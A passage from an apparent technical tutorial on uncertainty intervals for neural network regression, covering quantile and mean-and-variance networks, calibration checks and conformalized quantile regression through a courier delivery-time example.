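In step 5, the pull on an output depends only on whether the trip is longer or shorter than that output. If the 0.95 output is 50 minutes, a 55-minute trip pulls it up with strength 0.95, and a 36-minute trip pulls it down with strength 0.05. The pulls balance when there are 19 trips below the output for each trip above it. A 155-minute trip would pull no harder than the 55-minute one, so a single wrong record has a limited effect if there are enough trips. With squared error, the pull grows with the distance between the trip and the output.

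Suppose the trained network outputs 21, 30 and 50 minutes for 10 km. The median, 30 minutes, is the point prediction, and the 90% interval runs from 21 to 50 minutes. Nine of the ten recorded trips fall inside the interval, which extends 20 minutes above the median but only 9 below it.

### The mean-and-variance network

The main alternative also has two or three numbers to learn per input, but it assumes a shape for the noise. A mean-and-variance network, which Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994, outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. Its loss comes from the formula for the bell curve:

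loss = ½ [log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²]

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for missing the outcome but increases the logarithm term. If the network had to output the same two numbers for all ten trips, the loss would be smallest at the trips' mean, 32.4, and variance, 86. In practice, the network outputs the logarithm of the variance so that the variance is always positive.

Any quantile can be computed from the two outputs as μ + zσ, where z is the matching quantile of the standard bell curve, 1.645 for the 0.95 level. The courier's 90% interval at 10 km would be 32.4 ± 1.645 × 9.27, or 17.1 to 47.7 minutes. Its lower end is almost five minutes shorter than the fastest trip. Under this bell curve, a trip of 55 minutes or more should happen about once in 135 trips, but the courier's actual rate was one in ten.

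With a bell curve, a change in the slowest trip can also move both ends of the interval. If that trip had taken 75 minutes instead of 55, the mean would rise to 34.4 and the standard deviation to 14.6, and the interval would run from 10.4 to 58.4 minutes. The lower end drops by almost seven minutes even though none of the fast trips changed.

When the noise is close to a bell curve, assuming one is an advantage, because every trip helps to determine the ends of the interval and the quantiles can't come out in the wrong order. Brettin and Zanna found that a bell curve described daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations fairly well. For rainfall, which is never negative and is often zero, their quantile network did much better than a mean-and-variance network.

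In one particle physics project, the better of the two designs also depended on the process being modelled. Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, trained networks to approximate slow calculations for two collision processes at the Large Hadron Collider. For the simpler process, the networks' errors did not follow a bell curve, and the mean-and-variance intervals were far too wide where data were plentiful. The quantile network's coverage there was much closer to the target. For the more complex process, the errors were closer to a bell curve, and the mean-and-variance network was more accurate.

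### Tests on small tabular datasets

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz compared Simultaneous Quantile Regression with five other methods in 2019. They used eight small public datasets, asked for 95% intervals and repeated each experiment with 20 random starts. They counted a model as acceptable if its intervals contained between 92.5% and 97.5% of the validation points. Only their own method and the mean-and-variance network produced acceptable models on all eight datasets. The other four methods, which included two kinds of decision-tree ensemble, each failed to do so on at least two datasets.

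| Dataset | Mean-and-variance: width | Mean-and-variance: coverage | Quantile network: width | Quantile network: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.32 | 94% | 0.31 | 94% |
| Power | 0.18 | 94% | 0.18 | 93% |
| Wine | 0.49 | 94% | 0.45 | 93% |
| Yacht | 0.03 | 93% | 0.06 | 93% |
| Naval | 0.15 | 96% | 0.12 | 95% |
| Energy | 0.12 | 94% | 0.08 | 94% |
| Boston | 0.55 | 94% | 0.36 | 92% |
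| Kin8nm | 0.20 | 93% | 0.23 | 93% |

The quantile network's intervals were narrower on five datasets, wider on two and equal on one. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz conclude that their method found the narrowest well-calibrated intervals overall, but the table supports only a weaker claim. On Boston, where the difference in width was largest, the quantile network's coverage was two percentage points lower, and the width of the mean-and-variance intervals varied by about 0.20 between runs. The result is now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that both designs were sound choices for small tabular datasets.

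A later comparison favours fixed levels over Simultaneous Quantile Regression. In *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) tested 90% intervals on 12 datasets, including the eight above, and counted coverage within 2.5 percentage points of 90% as meeting the target. A network with two outputs, for the 0.05 and 0.95 levels, met the target on all 12. Simultaneous Quantile Regression met it on nine when they used the same two levels, but on only five when they picked the narrowest pair of levels for each input, because the network tends to have underestimated the width of that pair. They attribute the general gap to learning every quantile being harder than learning two. Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, report that Simultaneous Quantile Regression was unstable and poorly calibrated on networks that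 process linked data, such as road maps or social networks.

The courier knows which levels it needs, so three fixed outputs are the better choice. A network that takes the level as an input makes sense when users will ask for different levels later.

Pouplin and colleagues also object that an interval that leaves out equal shares on both sides is wider than necessary when outcomes are skewed, which applies to fixed levels too. Their method trains the two ends together, without assigning a level to either, and penalizes width. On simulated skewed noise with an 80% target, it gave intervals averaging 1.50 wide, against 1.61 for standard quantile regression, at nearly the same coverage. For the courier, the range from 22 to 38.5 minutes contains eight of the ten trips, just like the range from 23 to 48, and is 8.5 minutes narrower. But it is narrower because it leaves out the two latest trips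 and none of the early ones. A customer who has to wait at home cares most about late deliveries, so the wider range is more useful here.

### Crossing quantiles

A network that predicts many quantiles can give a higher value for the 0.90 quantile than for the 0.95 quantile. For an 18 km trip, it might predict 79 minutes at level 0.90 and 77 at level 0.95. True quantiles can't cross like this, because a value with 95% of outcomes below it can't be lower than a value with 90% below it. Crossing happens because each output has its own estimation error, and these errors may be larger than the gap between neighbouring quantiles. It should be rare between levels as far apart as 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95.

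The same errors can distort an interval between close levels even when nobody notices a crossing. Dubey and colleagues used a quantile network with 49 outputs. The coverage of the interval between two levels should shrink towards zero as the levels approach the median, but in their tests it levelled off at around 10%. They attribute this to small random differences in how well each output had converged during training.

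The easiest remedy is to sort the outputs, which never increases the training loss. If the output q₁ for a lower level τ₁ is greater than the output q₂ for a higher level τ₂, swapping them reduces the sum of the two pinball losses by (τ₂ − τ₁)(q₁ − q₂), whatever the outcome. In the 18 km example, the reduction is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. However, sorting doesn't make the estimates precise. A network whose outputs cross often has too little data for so many levels.

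Brettin and Zanna discourage crossing by adding a penalty to the training loss for each pair of neighbouring levels. The penalty is a constant times max(0, lower-level output − higher-level output). It is zero when the outputs are in order and 2 times the constant in the 18 km example.

A third approach prevents the quantiles from crossing by changing what the network outputs. It outputs the lowest quantile and a raw number for each gap between successive quantiles. The softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ), turns each raw number into a positive gap. Raw outputs of 21, 9 and 20 give quantiles of 21, 30 and 50 minutes. If the middle output were −2, the gap would be 0.13 and the median 21.13, still above the lowest quantile. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) applies this to the logarithm of survival times. Using the logarithm keeps the predicted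 times positive, which would suit delivery times too. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) uses a similar design, in which one part of the network outputs an average level and another outputs non-negative gaps.

The positive gaps prevent crossing, whereas the penalty only makes it less likely. Giving the network the level as an input also reduces crossing, but Ye and colleagues still found a few cases, mostly in the background of their images. More training data helps too. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) proves that, for linear models, crossing becomes unlikely once the training set is large enough. Sorting is probably enough for the courier's three levels.

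### Overfitting

A network overfits when it learns chance patterns in the training examples that don't recur in new ones. In a quantile network, this makes the intervals too narrow. The pinball loss is zero at every level when the prediction equals the outcome. If no two training trips have the same distance, a large enough network can reach zero loss by outputting each trip's recorded time at all three levels, and its 90% interval for each of those trips will then have zero width.

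Networks rarely go that far, but the early signs are easy to see. The training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise, and the intervals contain a larger share of the training trips than of the validation trips. The usual remedy is to stop training at the lowest validation loss. Dubey and colleagues set aside a third of their 300,000 examples for validation. A smaller network, a penalty on large weights or more data also helps.

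The pinball loss is a better guide than coverage for deciding when to stop training. A network that ignores distance and gives every trip the same interval can match the target coverage overall, but its pinball loss will be higher than that of a network whose intervals fit each distance. The courier shouldn't use the validation trips to report its final coverage. It used those trips to choose the stopping point, so coverage on them is likely to be slightly better than on new ones.

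### Under-coverage

Quantile regression tends to produce intervals that contain too few new outcomes, even when the model is of the right type and there are more examples than weights. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for a linear model with bell-curve inputs. If d is the number of inputs per example and n the number of training examples, then for a level τ above 0.5 and a small ratio d/n,

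coverage ≈ τ − (τ − ½) × d/n

Here coverage means the share of new outcomes at or below the estimated quantile. With ten examples per input, coverage is about 86% instead of 90% at τ = 0.9, and it is 4.5 points too low at τ = 0.95. Applying the formula to both ends of a 90% interval gives a coverage of about 81%.

The main cause is that errors in the estimated quantile do not cancel out. The estimate will be too high for some inputs and too low for others, and outcomes are denser below a high quantile than above it. In the example of ten trips, a limit of 48 minutes covers nine. A limit 15 minutes higher covers all ten, while one 15 minutes lower covers only seven. If the limit is too high half the time and too low half the time, it covers an average of 8.5 trips instead of nine.

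Neural networks can do much worse than the formula for linear models suggests. Bai and colleagues trained three-layer networks to predict the 0.9 quantile on six real datasets, and coverage on test data ranged from 63% to 89%. Wider networks had lower coverage. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 1,599 training examples and 100 inputs, coverage fell from 76% to 63% as layer width rose from 64 to 512 units. When they kept the wide network's earlier layers fixed at their starting values and trained only the last one, coverage was 88%, and a linear model reached 89%. This suggests that much of the shortfall came from the number of adjustable weights. The courier, with one input and thousands of trips, should have a smaller shortfall than a firm with 100 inputs.

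Training at a more extreme level can offset the bias. With d/n = 0.1, the formula above gives 90% coverage at a level of about 0.944. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, choose the level from the data instead. They leave out each training example in turn, check whether the model fitted to the others covers it, and pick the level at which the right share is covered. With 300 examples and 90 inputs, uncorrected linear quantile regression missed more than twice as many outcomes as it should have. When there are more than about ten inputs per hundred examples, they also penalise large coefficients, because adjusting the level is not enough on its own. Their second correction adds a constant to the predicted quantile.

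Gibbs and colleagues can leave out each example with little computation because linear models allow a mathematical shortcut. A neural network would need retraining for every example left out, so it is more practical to measure the errors on a calibration set and widen the interval accordingly. This correction can also narrow the interval, which is useful because, according to *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, quantile networks occasionally produce intervals that are too wide.

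### Unstable tails

Estimates at extreme levels vary more than those near the median. If the courier trains its network several times on different samples of its trips, the 0.5 output at 10 km may move by a minute and the 0.95 output by several. The estimate from a plain sample of n outcomes has a standard error of about

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

where f(q) is the density of outcomes at the quantile, that is, the share of outcomes per minute there. Few outcomes fall in the tail, so f(q) is small and the error is large. For a bell curve, the error at level 0.95 is 1.7 times the error at the median. If delays followed an exponential distribution, which has many short delays and a few very long ones, it would be 4.4 times as large.

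If a firm has 1,000 trips spread evenly from 1 to 20 km, about 50 will lie above the true 0.95 quantile, or fewer than three per kilometre. About ten in total will lie above the 0.99 quantile.

Luo, Wu and Wu (2026), in *ConquerNet*, point out that sparse data also slow down training. The slope of the expected loss is F(q) − τ, and where outcomes are rare, F(q) barely changes with q. The loss is therefore almost flat around its minimum, and its slope there is too small to guide training well. The kink in the pinball loss makes training harder still, because the pull on the 0.95 output switches abruptly between 0.95 upwards and 0.05 downwards when the output passes a recorded time. They replace the loss at each error with its average over a small window of nearby errors, which rounds off the kink. In their simulations, this improved on ordinary quantile networks at every level they tried,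 most of all at very high and very low ones. They note that smoothing can't fully make up for a lack of outcomes in the tail.

Another remedy is to train for less extreme quantiles and then restore the coverage with a correction on held-out data, as *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes. The courier could train for the 0.1 and 0.9 levels, which leave twice as many trips outside the range as the 0.05 and 0.95 levels, and then widen the interval until it covers 90%. The interval can end up too wide if the firm chooses the training levels badly. If an 80% interval would serve customers as well, promising 80% is simpler.

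### Underfitting

A network that is too small, or that stops training too soon, misses real patterns. Its loss is high on both the training and validation sets, and its intervals may have nearly the same width for every input, which would again leave the courier's longest trips with too little coverage. The first things to try are a larger network, longer training or a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

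If the quantile network still fits poorly and the firm already has an accurate network for point predictions, it can predict the quantiles of that network's errors instead. *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) justifies working with errors on the grounds that outcomes may vary a great deal while a good predictor's errors stay close to zero. The courier would subtract its point predictions from the recorded times, train a small quantile network on the differences, and add the predicted quantiles to the point prediction. At 10 km, where the point prediction is 32.4 minutes, error quantiles of −11.4 and +17.6 would give the same interval as before, 21 to 50 minutes. The approach is sensible, but neither *Online Multivalid Learning* nor *Getting more from your regression model* (2022), which adds intervals to an existing model in a similar way, tests whether it fixes underfitting in quantile networks.

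The errors must come from trips that the point predictor did not train on. A flexible network's errors are smaller on its training trips than on new ones, so intervals based on them would be too narrow. *Getting more from your regression model* recommends out-of-bag errors for models that average many predictors, each trained on a different sample of the data. Each example's error is then computed using only the predictors that did not train on it. With a single network, the courier can split its trips into five parts, train on four, record the errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.

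### Why the interval reflects only data uncertainty

The pinball loss trains a network to output the quantiles of the outcomes at each distance, and those quantiles do not depend on the number of trips. If the courier copied the records of its ten 10 km trips a thousand times, F(q) would not change for any q, so its minimum would stay in the same place. A network trained on ten trips and one trained on ten thousand can therefore output the same interval of 21 to 50 minutes, although the estimate from ten trips is far less reliable. A mean-and-variance network has the same limitation, because copying the trips changes neither their mean nor their variance.

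Limited data shifts the ends of the interval at random and, through overfitting, usually makes the interval narrower. This is misleading, because a firm that knows little should quote a wider one.

The problem is more serious at 30 km because no trip contributes to the loss there. Suppose the courier's quantile network outputs 65, 88 and 130 minutes for the address 30 km away. The interval is wide because delays grew with distance up to 20 km and the network extended that pattern. Its width doesn't account for the possibility that drivers take the motorway.

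Dubey and colleagues found poor coverage at the highest collision energies, where they had few training examples. Intervals that should have covered 68% of outcomes covered almost none in some places for the simpler process, and fewer than 20% at high energies for the more complex one. The mean-and-variance network did better on the more complex process, covering 50% to 60%, still below the target.

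Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz treat their quantile intervals as an estimate of data uncertainty only. They train a separate set of functions, called orthonormal certificates, to detect inputs unlike the training data.

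## Checking and correcting an interval's coverage

Suppose the courier replaces its quantile network with one that has many more weights, and the new network's intervals cover too few new outcomes, as happened with the wide networks that Bai and colleagues tested. Its 90% interval at 10 km runs from 26 to 42 minutes, whereas the old one ran from 21 to 50. Only seven of the ten recorded 10 km trips fall inside the new interval. The courier needs a way to compare such intervals and correct the bad ones.

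### The interval score

The interval score combines an interval's width and its misses in one number, and lower is better. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, treat it as the standard measure for interval forecasts. Let ℓ be the lower end, u the upper end, y the outcome and α the tolerated share of misses, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Then

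score = u − ℓ if y is inside the interval

score = (u − ℓ) + (2/α)(ℓ − y) if y < ℓ

score = (u − ℓ) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so an observation one minute outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 minutes of extra width.

The table gives the average scores of four intervals over the ten recorded 10 km trips.

| Interval (minutes) | Width | Trips inside | Average penalty | Average score |
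|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 42 | 16 | 7 | 38 | 54 |
| 21 to 50 | 29 | 9 | 10 | 39 |
| 0 to 48 | 48 | 9 | 14 | 62 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

The new network's interval is the narrowest, but its misses cost more than the width it saves.

The interval score is the sum of two pinball losses multiplied by 2/α. If the outcome y lies inside the interval from ℓ to u, the loss at level α/2 is (α/2)(y − ℓ) and the loss at level 1 − α/2 is (α/2)(u − y). Their sum is (α/2)(u − ℓ), so the score is the interval's width. If the outcome lies above the interval, the sum is larger by y − u, which adds (2/α)(y − u) to the score. For the 55-minute trip and the interval from 26 to 42, the two losses are 0.05 × 29 = 1.45 and 0.95 × 13 = 12.35. Their sum times 20 is 276, which equals 16 + 20 × 13.

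The best endpoints for a 90% interval are therefore the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. Training a network on those two levels minimises the interval score on the training trips, so the courier should compute the score on trips not used for training.

### Why coverage alone is a weak test

The intervals from 21 to 50 and from 0 to 48 minutes both contain nine of the ten trips, so they have the same coverage, but their scores are 39 and 62. A firm could also get close to 90% coverage without telling any customer anything useful, by quoting "0 to 1,000 minutes" to nine customers in ten and a single arbitrary minute to the tenth.

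Coverage also doesn't measure which side of the interval the misses fall on. Allen and colleagues therefore call a 90% interval calibrated only if 5% of outcomes fall below it and 5% above. The courier can check this without extra data by counting early and late misses separately.

Allen and colleagues split the average score further, into uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration. Uncertainty is the score of the best single interval the firm could quote for every trip. Discrimination is the improvement from choosing the best ends separately for each interval the network outputs. Miscalibration is how much worse the network's own ends score than those best ends. If the best single interval scored 60, the best ends 42 and the network 45, the split would be 60 − 18 + 3 = 45. Low discrimination means the intervals hardly distinguish predictable trips from unpredictable ones, which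 a correction for coverage won't fix. The best ends are unknown, so Allen and colleagues estimate them by assuming that higher predicted ends go with higher outcomes.

Other measures are in use, but they often disagree. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on 26 datasets and found that several gave contradictory results for the same predictions. It rates the coverage width-based criterion as one of the two most dependable. This criterion multiplies the average width by a factor that grows as coverage falls below the target, so intervals of zero width get a perfect score of zero even if they contain none of the observed values. The interval score doesn't have this flaw, so it's the safer choice, along with coverage itself. But the interval score is in minutes, so scores for long and short trips aren't comparable.

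### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) measures how far outcomes fall outside a network's intervals on held-out data and moves both ends by the amount needed to reach the target coverage. Romano, Patterson and Candès published it in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. It has these steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set of n labelled examples that play no part in training.
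2. Train the quantile network on the remaining data.
3. For each calibration example, compute the score E = max(lower end − y, y − upper end).
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one ranked k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it Q.
5. For every new input, output the interval from (lower end − Q) to (upper end + Q).

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, with a positive sign if the outcome is outside the interval and a negative sign if it is inside. For the interval from 26 to 42 minutes, a 44-minute trip has a score of 2 and a 31-minute trip has a score of −5.

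Suppose the courier has 19 calibration trips of various lengths. Fifteen fall inside the network's intervals. Of the other four, one is 2 minutes below its interval, and three are above theirs by 1, 3 and 11 minutes. With α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the courier uses the 18th smallest score, which is 3 minutes. The interval at 10 km changes from [26, 42] to [23, 45]. The corrected intervals contain 18 of the 19 calibration trips, all but the one that was 11 minutes above.

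The correction can also narrow the intervals. If the 18th score had been −2, at least 18 of the trips would have been 2 minutes or more inside their intervals, and the 10 km interval would have shrunk to [28, 40].

Romano and co-authors tested the method on 11 datasets, with 20 random splits of each and a target coverage of 90%. Interval widths are in multiples of the average absolute outcome.

| Method | Average width | Average coverage |
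|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Quantile network with CQR | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Point prediction ± a constant | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Point prediction ± a constant × predicted error size | 1.81 | 89.95% |

The last three methods use a calibration set, and all reach the target coverage. CQR has the narrowest intervals because the quantile network adapts their width to the input. Its intervals were even narrower than those of the uncorrected quantile network, although that network trained on all the data and the CQR network on only half. One reason is that the correction narrows intervals that are too wide.

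A variant corrects each end separately. It ranks the early misses (lower end − y) and the late misses (y − upper end) in two lists and takes the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉ from each. For the 19 trips, that is the largest score in each list, 2 minutes early and 11 minutes late, so the 10 km interval becomes [24, 53]. At most 5% of trips should then be later than the upper end. In the same tests, separate correction raised the average width from 1.40 to 1.58. The courier may accept wider intervals, since its customers mind late deliveries most.

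Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, build intervals without a calibration set. They train a separate network for each of many fixed values to predict the probability that the outcome is at or below that value. The courier would choose two times whose predicted probabilities differ by at least 0.9. The method's coverage guarantee depends on how well the networks estimate those probabilities. CQR's 90% guarantee holds for any network, even an untrained one, though an untrained network would give very wide intervals.

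### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed process are exchangeable. Records drawn at random without replacement from a single archive are also exchangeable, although they aren't independent. If snow slows traffic, trips recorded in summer and a new trip in January are not exchangeable.

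The network is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration trips, so the score is the same function for those trips and the new one. If the trips are exchangeable, so are their scores. Assuming no ties, the new trip's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. The chance that it is at most Q, the calibration score ranked k, is therefore k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make this at least 1 − α. The new outcome falls inside the corrected interval exactly when its score is at most Q, so the interval covers it with probability at least 1 − α.

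With 19 calibration trips, the new trip's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked. The new trip's time is inside the interval if its score is among the lowest 18, which happens 90% of the time. In general, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. Ties can only raise coverage. Romano and co-authors saw this on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where one version of their method had coverage above the target. A courier that records times in whole minutes will have many ties, so its intervals may be slightly too wide.

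With only 8 calibration trips, k is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9. There is no ninth calibration score, so the rule sets Q to infinity, and no finite interval guarantees 90% coverage. Even an interval based on the largest calibration score would fail 11% of the time, because the new trip's score is the largest of the nine with probability 1/9. A finite interval needs at least 9 calibration trips to guarantee 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

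The argument fails if the calibration trips also served as training trips, because their scores are then not exchangeable with a new trip's.

### How much coverage varies with the calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the courier might have collected, so coverage with the set it actually has may be higher or lower. If the 19 trips happen to include few delays, Q will be too small and every interval quoted afterwards will be too narrow.

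For independent trips without ties, the size of this effect doesn't depend on the network or the delays. The share of all scores below the calibration score ranked k follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which has a standard deviation of roughly √(α(1 − α)/n).

| Calibration trips | Rank used for a 90% interval | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points |
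| 100 | 91 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.95 points |

With 19 calibration trips, about one calibration set in 12 gives a true coverage below 80%. With 100 trips, coverage lies between about 84% and 95% for most calibration sets, and with 1,000 it lies between 88% and 92%. Dubey and colleagues saw the same pattern in their particle physics project. Coverage fluctuated strongly with 50 calibration points and stayed near the target from about 500 points onward. They cite 1,000 as a practical minimum.

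A firm that can't collect that many can use a higher-ranked score. With 100 trips and the 91st score, true coverage is below 90% for about 45% of calibration sets. With the 95th score, that falls to about 6%, and average coverage rises to 94%. The intervals are wider, but the firm's own coverage is much more likely to be at least 90%.

The courier should measure the final coverage on a third set of trips that were not used to train the network or correct its intervals. If true coverage is 90%, the share measured on m test trips has a standard error of √(0.09/m), which is 2.1 percentage points for 200 trips.

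### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

CQR moves both ends outward by the same 3 minutes at every distance. A raw interval of 7 to 11 minutes at 2 km would become 4 to 14, two and a half times as wide, while a wide interval at 20 km would grow by only a small fraction of its width. If the network's misses are mostly on long trips, short trips end up with too much coverage and long ones with too little.

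In a case reported by Dubey and colleagues, the correction narrowed every interval because coverage was too high overall. Coverage moved closer to the target at low collision energies, where most of the data lay, but fell further below it at high energies, where it was already worst.

Without assumptions about the data, no useful correction can guarantee 90% coverage at each distance. Suppose a method did guarantee it for every possible process. Imagine a process in which trips within a tiny window around 10 km take 5,000 minutes and all other trips behave as usual. If the window is narrow enough, a thousand recorded trips will almost certainly include none from it, so the data will look just like the real courier's and the method will output the same interval at 10 km. The guarantee has to hold for this process too, so the interval must usually contain 5,000 minutes. The same argument works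 for any other number, so the method must output the interval from minus infinity to infinity, as *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) states.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, credit the result to Vovk in 2012, Lei and Wasserman in 2014 and Foygel Barber and co-authors in 2021. Conditional coverage can still be good despite this result. Real delivery times at 10.00 km and 10.01 km are nearly the same, and a network that learns the quantiles well will come close to 90% coverage at both. But this assumes that times change smoothly with distance, which can't be proved from the ranks.

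The courier can still get guarantees for groups of trips by sorting its calibration trips into distance bands fixed in advance and computing a separate Q for each band. The rank argument then applies within each band. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and its drawback is that each band has fewer trips. With 1,000 calibration trips spread evenly over 1 to 20 km, bands of 1 km would hold about 50 trips each, and the standard deviation of coverage within a band would be about 4 percentage points. With four bands of equal size, it would be about 2 points.

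### Checks by group

The simplest check is to group test trips by something known before the trip starts, such as distance or departure hour, and compute the coverage in each group. Each group's coverage should be within about two standard errors of 90%. Small groups produce false alarms. With 20 groups of 50 trips, the lowest coverage will typically be a little above 80% even if the true coverage is 90% in every group. The courier should therefore recheck the worst group on new trips before acting.

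Checking coverage within groups defined by the outcome is a mistake. If the interval for a 10 km trip is 21 to 50 minutes, it contains none of the trips that took longer than 50, however good it is. In a simulation by Braun and colleagues, intervals that were correct at every input failed a check of this kind.

Grouping by interval width can reveal problems only when the widths vary. If coverage is 80% for the widest quarter of the intervals and 96% for the narrowest quarter, the network underestimates how much the difficult trips vary.

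Another check, worst-slab coverage, searches for the region where coverage is lowest. With one input, it compares ranges of distance that each hold at least a set share of the trips, such as 10%, and finds the one with the lowest coverage. With several inputs, it forms many weighted sums of them and searches over ranges of each sum. The lowest value found in any search is partly due to chance, so *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) recommends finding the region on one half of the test data and measuring its coverage on the other half.

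Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict which intervals will miss. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can predict misses better than the constant guess of 90%. The check works like this:

1. Label each test trip 1 if its outcome fell inside the interval and 0 if it didn't.
2. Divide the test trips into five parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict the label from the inputs.
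3. Where the classifier predicts coverage above 90%, record the label minus 0.9. Where it predicts less, record 0.9 minus the label.
4. Average the recorded numbers over all the test trips.

The result, called L1-ERT, estimates how far coverage typically is from the target at a given input, and on average it underestimates this gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 trips, fixed-width intervals covered 760 of 800 short trips and 140 of 200 long ones, whereas 90% coverage in each group would have meant 720 and 180. A classifier that separated short from long trips would give (760 − 720 + 180 − 140)/1,000 = 0.08, an average deviation of 8 percentage points.

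Braun and colleagues simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. They compared fixed-width intervals with ideal ones on a test set of 1,500 points.

| Check | Fixed-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| L1-ERT (true value 0.098 for fixed width) | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average gap over groups of similar inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |

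Only L1-ERT separated the two cases clearly. The groups mixed inputs with high and low noise, so their gaps did not reveal the problem, and the worst-slab search indicated a large failure even for ideal intervals. Plain groups work well with one input such as distance, as Braun and colleagues also note. The classifier is worth using when the courier adds departure time, weather and parcel size. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM, a fast program based on decision trees, which needed about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 test points.

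### Methods that improve conditional coverage

Chen and Li (2025) point out in *Colorful Pinball* that the pinball loss doesn't measure errors in coverage. A one-minute error in a quantile estimate shifts coverage by 3 percentage points where 3% of outcomes fall in each minute, but by only half a point where 0.5% do. The squared coverage error is 36 times as large in the denser region, but the extra pinball loss is only 6 times as large, so ordinary training gives too little weight to errors in dense regions.

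Their method divides the calibration set into three parts and works with the errors of an existing point predictor. On the first part, a network learns the 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 quantiles of the error size for each input. The method gives more weight to inputs whose 0.88 and 0.92 quantiles are close together, because errors are dense there. On the second part, it retrains the 0.90 output with the weighted pinball loss. It uses the third part to compute a constant correction from ranks, as in CQR, so the overall coverage guarantee still holds.

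Chen and Li tested their method on eight datasets with a target coverage of 90%. Averaged over the datasets, worst-slab coverage was 72% for constant-width intervals around point predictions, 83% for CQR and 88% for their method with its stabilised weights. An older idea, learning the quantiles of the errors on the calibration set, reached 85% without any weights, which is about half of the gain over CQR. On data from a simulated ship's engine, coverage was 54% for the constant-width intervals, 70% for CQR and 83% for their method.

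The gain is smaller for problems like the courier's, where there is a single outcome to predict. On the three datasets of this kind, the method raised worst-slab coverage over CQR by 0.7 to 2.4 points, about as much as the results varied between repetitions. The interval in those tests was also symmetric around the point prediction, so for the courier's skewed delays it would put most of its misses on the late side.

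FALCON, a method by Dubey and colleagues, makes the correction depend on the input. They chose ten windows along the range of collision energies, generated 100 new examples in each and computed a separate correction for each window. They then joined the ten corrections with straight lines to get one for every energy, and used 5,000 calibration points to compute a final constant that restores the overall guarantee. For the simpler process, coverage stayed near the 68% target across the energy range until the data became too sparse to measure it. The method depends on generating examples wherever they are needed, which a physics simulator can do easily, whereas the courier would have to send drivers out.

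*Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) forms the groups automatically. On its regression datasets, its method reduced the shortfall in the worst slab by 37% on average and L1-ERT by 15%. The 15% figure is probably the better guide to the typical improvement, because L1-ERT averages over all inputs and the worst slab is a single region.

### The address 30 km away

For the farther address, the new network outputs an interval of 70 to 102 minutes, and CQR widens it to 67 to 105. The extra 3 minutes at each end are calculated from calibration trips of 20 km or less, so they reflect nothing about the motorway. One of the five plausible networks from the earlier example predicts a mean of 112 minutes at 30 km, which is outside the corrected interval.

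The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to this address. The calibration trips all ran from 1 to 20 km, so a 30 km trip isn't exchangeable with them, and its score isn't equally likely to take any rank among theirs. Correcting by distance band would at least reveal the problem, because a band for trips over 20 km would hold no calibration trips and the rule would return an infinite interval. FALCON has the same limit, and its coverage dropped at energies beyond its last window.

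Some versions of the correction, such as *CLEAR*, widen the interval where model uncertainty is high, and others adjust for a known shift in the data. Plain CQR does neither, so the courier should not quote "67 to 105 minutes" as a 90% interval.

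## Estimating model uncertainty

The corrected interval of 67 to 105 minutes for the address 30 km away leaves out model uncertainty, so the courier has to estimate it separately. One ordinary network isn't enough, because training produces a single set of weights and doesn't show which other weights would have fitted the trips equally well. Some methods produce several plausible predictions and measure how much they differ. Others measure how far an input is from the training data, or train a network to output its own model uncertainty.

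### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement serves as the estimate of model uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed this use in 2017. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose a design that outputs a mean and a noise variance for each input.
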